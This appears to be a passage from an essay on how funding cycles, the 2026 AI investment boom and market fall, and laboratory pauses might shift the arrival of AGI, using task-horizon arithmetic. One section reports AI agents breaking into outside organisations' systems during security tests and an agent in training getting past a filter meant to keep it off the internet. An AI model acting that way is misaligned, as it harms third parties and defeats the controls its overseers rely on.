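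That bubble was in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Companies bought many of them, along with special computers to run them. The rules took a lot of work to maintain, and from about 1987 ordinary workstations could run the same programs for less. The market for the special computers collapsed around the time that Japan's Fifth Generation project and DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative were disappointing their funders.

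Even this winter probably delayed AGI less than its name suggests. Researchers still published the convolutional network in 1989 and the LSTM in 1997. Neural networks mainly needed better hardware, and computers kept getting faster because offices and video-game players were paying for them. A new winter would affect hardware progress more, because AI companies and their suppliers are now the main customers for the most advanced chips.

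### How a small programme kept neural networks alive

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) supported Geoffrey Hinton when he moved to Toronto in 1987. In 2004 it set up a programme for his group with initial funding of less than $400,000. The members already had university salaries and laboratories. CIFAR mainly paid for them to meet, compare unfinished work and bring their students together.

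In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train deep networks one layer at a time, and other researchers began to pay attention. AlexNet followed in 2012. If the programme had cost $1 million a year from 2004 to 2012, it would have cost a thousandth of what Sutskever's company, SSI, has raised.

CIFAR's money kept people in the field and in touch with one another, but it did not pay for everything they needed. Gamers had financed the development of graphics processors, and a group led by Fei-Fei Li had assembled the labelled photographs used to train AlexNet. Other small groups, which are easy to forget, had patient support and found nothing. The lesson for a future downturn is therefore only that a funder can keep an unfashionable approach alive very cheaply, though the approach may have to wait until somebody else pays for the hardware it needs.

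### Start-ups funded in hot markets

Booms can help unfashionable ideas too. Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, in *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (2013), compared American start-ups that first received venture capital in busy periods with those that first received it in quiet ones. The companies funded in busy periods were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that reached the stock market had higher valuations on their first day, more patents, and more citations to those patents. Careless investing alone would not explain these larger successes. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that investors back stranger ideas in busy periods, and found the same pattern among the most experienced investors.

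Investors who expect funding to be scarce will avoid ideas that take years to prove, including many that would have worked. Part of the reason is that a research company usually has to raise money several times. Suppose it needs two more rounds after the first. If investors are 90% likely to be available for each, it has an 81% chance of getting both. If they are only 50% likely to be available, the chance falls to 25%, however good its research is.

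The study covers start-ups of all kinds, and its citations and valuations are only a rough guide to whether a company made an important discovery. Still, it suggests that even if many research-first AI companies fail, as they will, this won't show that investors were foolish to fund them. It also suggests that a crash would most harm companies halfway through a long project. But a company like SSI, which already has billions of dollars, could keep going for years.

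However, a boom draws more researchers to some topics than to others. In the AAAI's survey, 74% of those who answered the questions on hype said it was driving the directions of AI research. Only 36% of respondents took that part of the survey, and people annoyed by hype were probably more likely to.

### Who pays for the present boom

The end of a boom is hard to predict. According to Brooks's chapter, the consulting firm Gartner thought in November 2024 that hype about generative AI had just passed its peak. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have roughly tripled their annual capital spending since then. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion and says they spent 84% as much in the third quarter alone as in all of 2024.

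Most of this money buys data centres and their equipment. The table combines figures from Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) and Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Free cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in minus its capital spending.

| Company, July–September 2026 | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
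| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Together | About $207 billion | About −$26 billion |

Over the first nine months of the year, the four companies' businesses brought in $498 billion in cash, and the companies invested $496.7 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. Their cash income grew by 24%, but their investment grew by 93%. In the third quarter they spent more than they took in, so they need savings or outside money to keep investing at that rate, and much more outside money to keep increasing it this fast.

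Large technology companies have begun to raise outside money. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of shares, and Meta is considering a sale of $95 billion. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* reports that borrowers of all kinds have issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026. Bank of America estimates that capital spending by the large cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash income, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

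The boom also has real customers. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter, and Amazon's rose by 39% to $46 billion. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) puts it at $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports $33.2 billion for nine months, which leaves about $16.9 billion for the third quarter. Quarterly growth therefore slowed from about 145% to 46%. Ege Erdil predicted such a slowdown for the industry, though growth of 46% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

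Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, but about $94 billion of it was an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value. Its operating loss in the third quarter was only 3% of revenue, or about $500 million. If investors suddenly stopped providing money, Anthropic could probably continue at close to its present size, but it would have much more trouble meeting its commitments to grow. The company has agreed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with much of it due over the period to 2045. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue would be at its third-quarter rate.

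### The market fall of November 2026

Investors had started to worry about these sums by late October, when their reaction to quarterly results cut about $900 billion from the value of the four large companies. The worst day was Friday 20 November, when the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by 3.7% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq by 5.3%. Their losses for the week were 8.6% and 10%, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026* (2026). CNN's *Wall Street sell-off wipes out Nasdaq’s gains for the year* reports that the Nasdaq was by then 18% below its record of 6 October and had lost about $8.7 trillion in value.

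Doubts about whether AI could repay the investment were only one cause of the sell-off. The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* also mentions the midterm elections, in which candidates who wanted to slow data-centre construction had won at state and federal level. Nvidia's shares fell by 14% that day. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November because of a scandal. The board reinstated him on 23 November, but most of the resulting rally disappeared within two days, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. New tariffs and the prospect of higher interest rates added to the fall.

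Share prices then partly recovered. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) reports that by 1 December Anthropic's shares cost $110.76, well above the $83 the company sold them for on 19 November. AI shares fell again on 4 December, leaving the Nasdaq about 12% below its record but still up 4.1% for the year, based on figures in La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026). So far this is a severe correction, but much smaller than the collapse of the late 1980s.

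The debt market matters more for the supply of compute, because many data centres depend on loans. On 9 November, before the worst day, Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* reported that some banks were reluctant to finance more AI projects even with guarantees from Google or Anthropic. Over the three months to early December, the extra interest that investors demand on data-centre bonds over safe debt rose by a median of 1.18 percentage points, but by only 0.15 points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

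CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, would have had to pay about 17.5% on new unsecured debt, so it decided not to borrow that way at such rates through 2027. But it expected to pay only 7–7.5% on its next loan, which would be secured by Nvidia chips and cover more than 90% of the related capital spending. CNA also reports that power-line delays had pushed the opening of one Chicago data centre into 2028, and that a rating agency had downgraded its bonds. Expensive debt will probably stop the weaker projects first and leave the largest companies able to build.

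There is no sign yet that the fall has slowed research. Anthropic went public the day before the worst of the fall, and had expected to raise about $85 billion even at a lower share price than it finally got. Dean's Discovery Loop announced its $1.2 billion in early December, although its investors may have committed the money earlier. Any effect on compute will come late, because companies are now opening data centres that they ordered in better times. Cancellations in late 2026 would mostly reduce the supply in 2028.

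### How a funding slowdown would move the date

METR's task horizon offers a rough way to estimate the delay from slower growth. Claude Mythos Preview had a task horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. A horizon of 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, is 125 times as long, which takes about seven doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach 2,000 hours after 28 months, in July 2028. If it doubles every eight months, it would take 56 months, until November 2030.

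But a slowdown that began in December 2026 would affect only later doublings. The next table assumes that Mythos Preview's task horizon was exactly 16 hours and that horizons kept doubling every four months until December.

| Growth from December 2026 | Date of a 2,000-hour task horizon |
|---|---|
| One doubling every four months | July 2028 |
| Every eight months for two years, then every four months again | July 2029 |
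| Every eight months permanently | February 2030 |
| None for two years, then every four months again | July 2030 |

If progress temporarily falls to half speed, the resulting delay is half as long as the slowdown. An ordinary investment slump of two or three years would therefore delay this milestone by a year or so, much less than the gap between Kokotajlo's forecasts and those of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The delay would be longer if AGI is many doublings beyond the 2,000-hour mark and growth never recovers.

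Slower investment might not halve the growth rate of the task horizon, of course. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker studied the connection in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). In their model, the task horizon depends on training compute and on better algorithms, and finding better algorithms also takes compute. Since both compute and the task horizon had grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derived a simple rule:

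growth rate of the task horizon = k × growth rate of compute

Here k is a constant. If compute doubles twice a year and the task horizon doubles three times a year, k is 1.5. If compute then doubles only once a year, the task horizon doubles every eight months. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, Whitfill and colleagues found that a month-long task horizon at 80% success could arrive seven years later than it would if the trend simply continued.

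Erdil gives a similar reason to expect algorithmic progress to slow along with compute growth. He thinks most important software improvements need large experiments to discover, and that many of them help only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues' results on the transformer support this view.

The seven-year delay is probably too long, however. The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up the search for algorithms, which METR now thinks is happening at Anthropic. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's recent acceleration, which would be surprising if progress always kept pace with compute. But AI systems that do research also need chips, so a prolonged shortage of compute would slow them too.

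Benjamin Todd argued in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) that compute and the research workforce have grown too fast for that growth to continue for long, so AGI will either arrive by about 2030 or become less likely in each later year. Spending by the big four companies, for example, has grown about 1.7-fold a year since 2024. At that rate it would reach some $6 trillion in 2030, about 5% of what the world now produces in a year. Companies could justify this only if AI were already earning enormous sums.

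To illustrate how much a slowdown in investment could affect the date, suppose that every tenfold increase in compute brings a 15% chance of AGI. While compute grows fourfold a year, the chance is about 9% a year. If budgets stop growing and compute rises by only 40% a year because chips get cheaper, the chance falls to about 2% a year.

| Growth of compute over the next ten years | Chance of AGI within ten years |
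|---|---|
| Fourfold a year throughout | 62% |
| Fourfold for four years, then 40% a year | 41% |
| 40% a year from the start | 21% |

A forecaster who thinks the boom is about to end should therefore move more probability beyond 2035, not just add two or three years to the median. The calculation assumes that compute brings AGI closer by itself. If Sutskever is right that the missing idea does not need much compute, a crash could even help by making researchers look for something cheaper than scaling, although it would also make their work harder to fund.

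### The pauses of 2026

The laboratories' own interruptions have been much shorter. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Other research continued. After its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

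OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter that was supposed to keep it off the internet. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would stop all other tool-using training, evaluation and operation of its most capable models, and would resume training once it was confident in new safeguards. A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. But by late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

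These pauses probably delayed AGI by weeks at most. Losing two months of progress would set the task horizon back by half a doubling, but OpenAI lost less than that because some of its work continued. Despite Anthropic's pause, METR found rapid progress there in October, and the company released new models on 9 November.

A laboratory can make up part of the time lost to a pause. Suppose it stops large training runs for six months while its supplier doubles the number of chips available to it. When training resumes, a run that would have taken four months takes two. The delay is therefore shorter than the pause, although the laboratory has still missed what it would have learned from the skipped runs. A funding slump causes a delay longer than the slump itself, because the data centres that nobody started during it are still missing when investment recovers.

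### Proposals to slow down, and the incentives against them

Dario Amodei wants a longer-lasting slowdown than these pauses. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He expected that "progress will still seem fast", and wanted society to use the extra time to deal with misuse, economic disruption and the danger of losing control of AI. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, an agreement between companies about the pace, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others.

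Mowshowitz reports that Amodei's second essay, published by early December, listed five things that legislation should include and described what Anthropic had already done on its own. By then, OpenAI had announced that it would admit evaluators in some form. Evaluators do not slow research directly, but they may make a pause more likely because they can point out a danger that a company would prefer to ignore.

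Amodei's emphasis on agreement makes sense, because one company's pause has little effect on when the first AGI arrives. Suppose three equally good laboratories each have the same chance of reaching AGI in any given month. If each would take six years on average alone, the first of them would succeed after two years on average. A six-month pause by one laboratory would delay that average date by about eight weeks, while a pause by all three would delay it by six months. A company that pauses alone also becomes less likely to be first, and so risks losing customers and influence over what happens next.

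Anthropic's finances put it under strong pressure to continue. Two months after the first essay, the company sold shares to the public and disclosed the $900.9 billion of commitments. It has to make those payments whether or not it trains a better model, and its customers can move to a competitor that has one. Anthropic can afford to pause for a few weeks, but during a year-long pause its revenue might stop growing while bills for new computing capacity came due, and lenders who were already nervous in November might refuse to help.

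Some incentives favour slowing down. Another escape by an AI agent could bring lawsuits, frighten customers or lead to strict regulation, and voters have shown that they will support candidates who oppose rapid construction. Impatient shareholders would also find it hard to overrule Anthropic's leaders, because Observer reports that Amodei and his six co-founders would together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A company behind its rivals may welcome a general slowdown because it would have time to catch up.

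Companies that agree on a pace also need a way to measure it. OpenAI has suggested the perplexity of its base models, but a limit on perplexity would have allowed most of the company's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit on training compute would be easier for outsiders to check, but it would not capture gains from better algorithms. The task horizon is already too uncertain at the top of its range to use as a limit.
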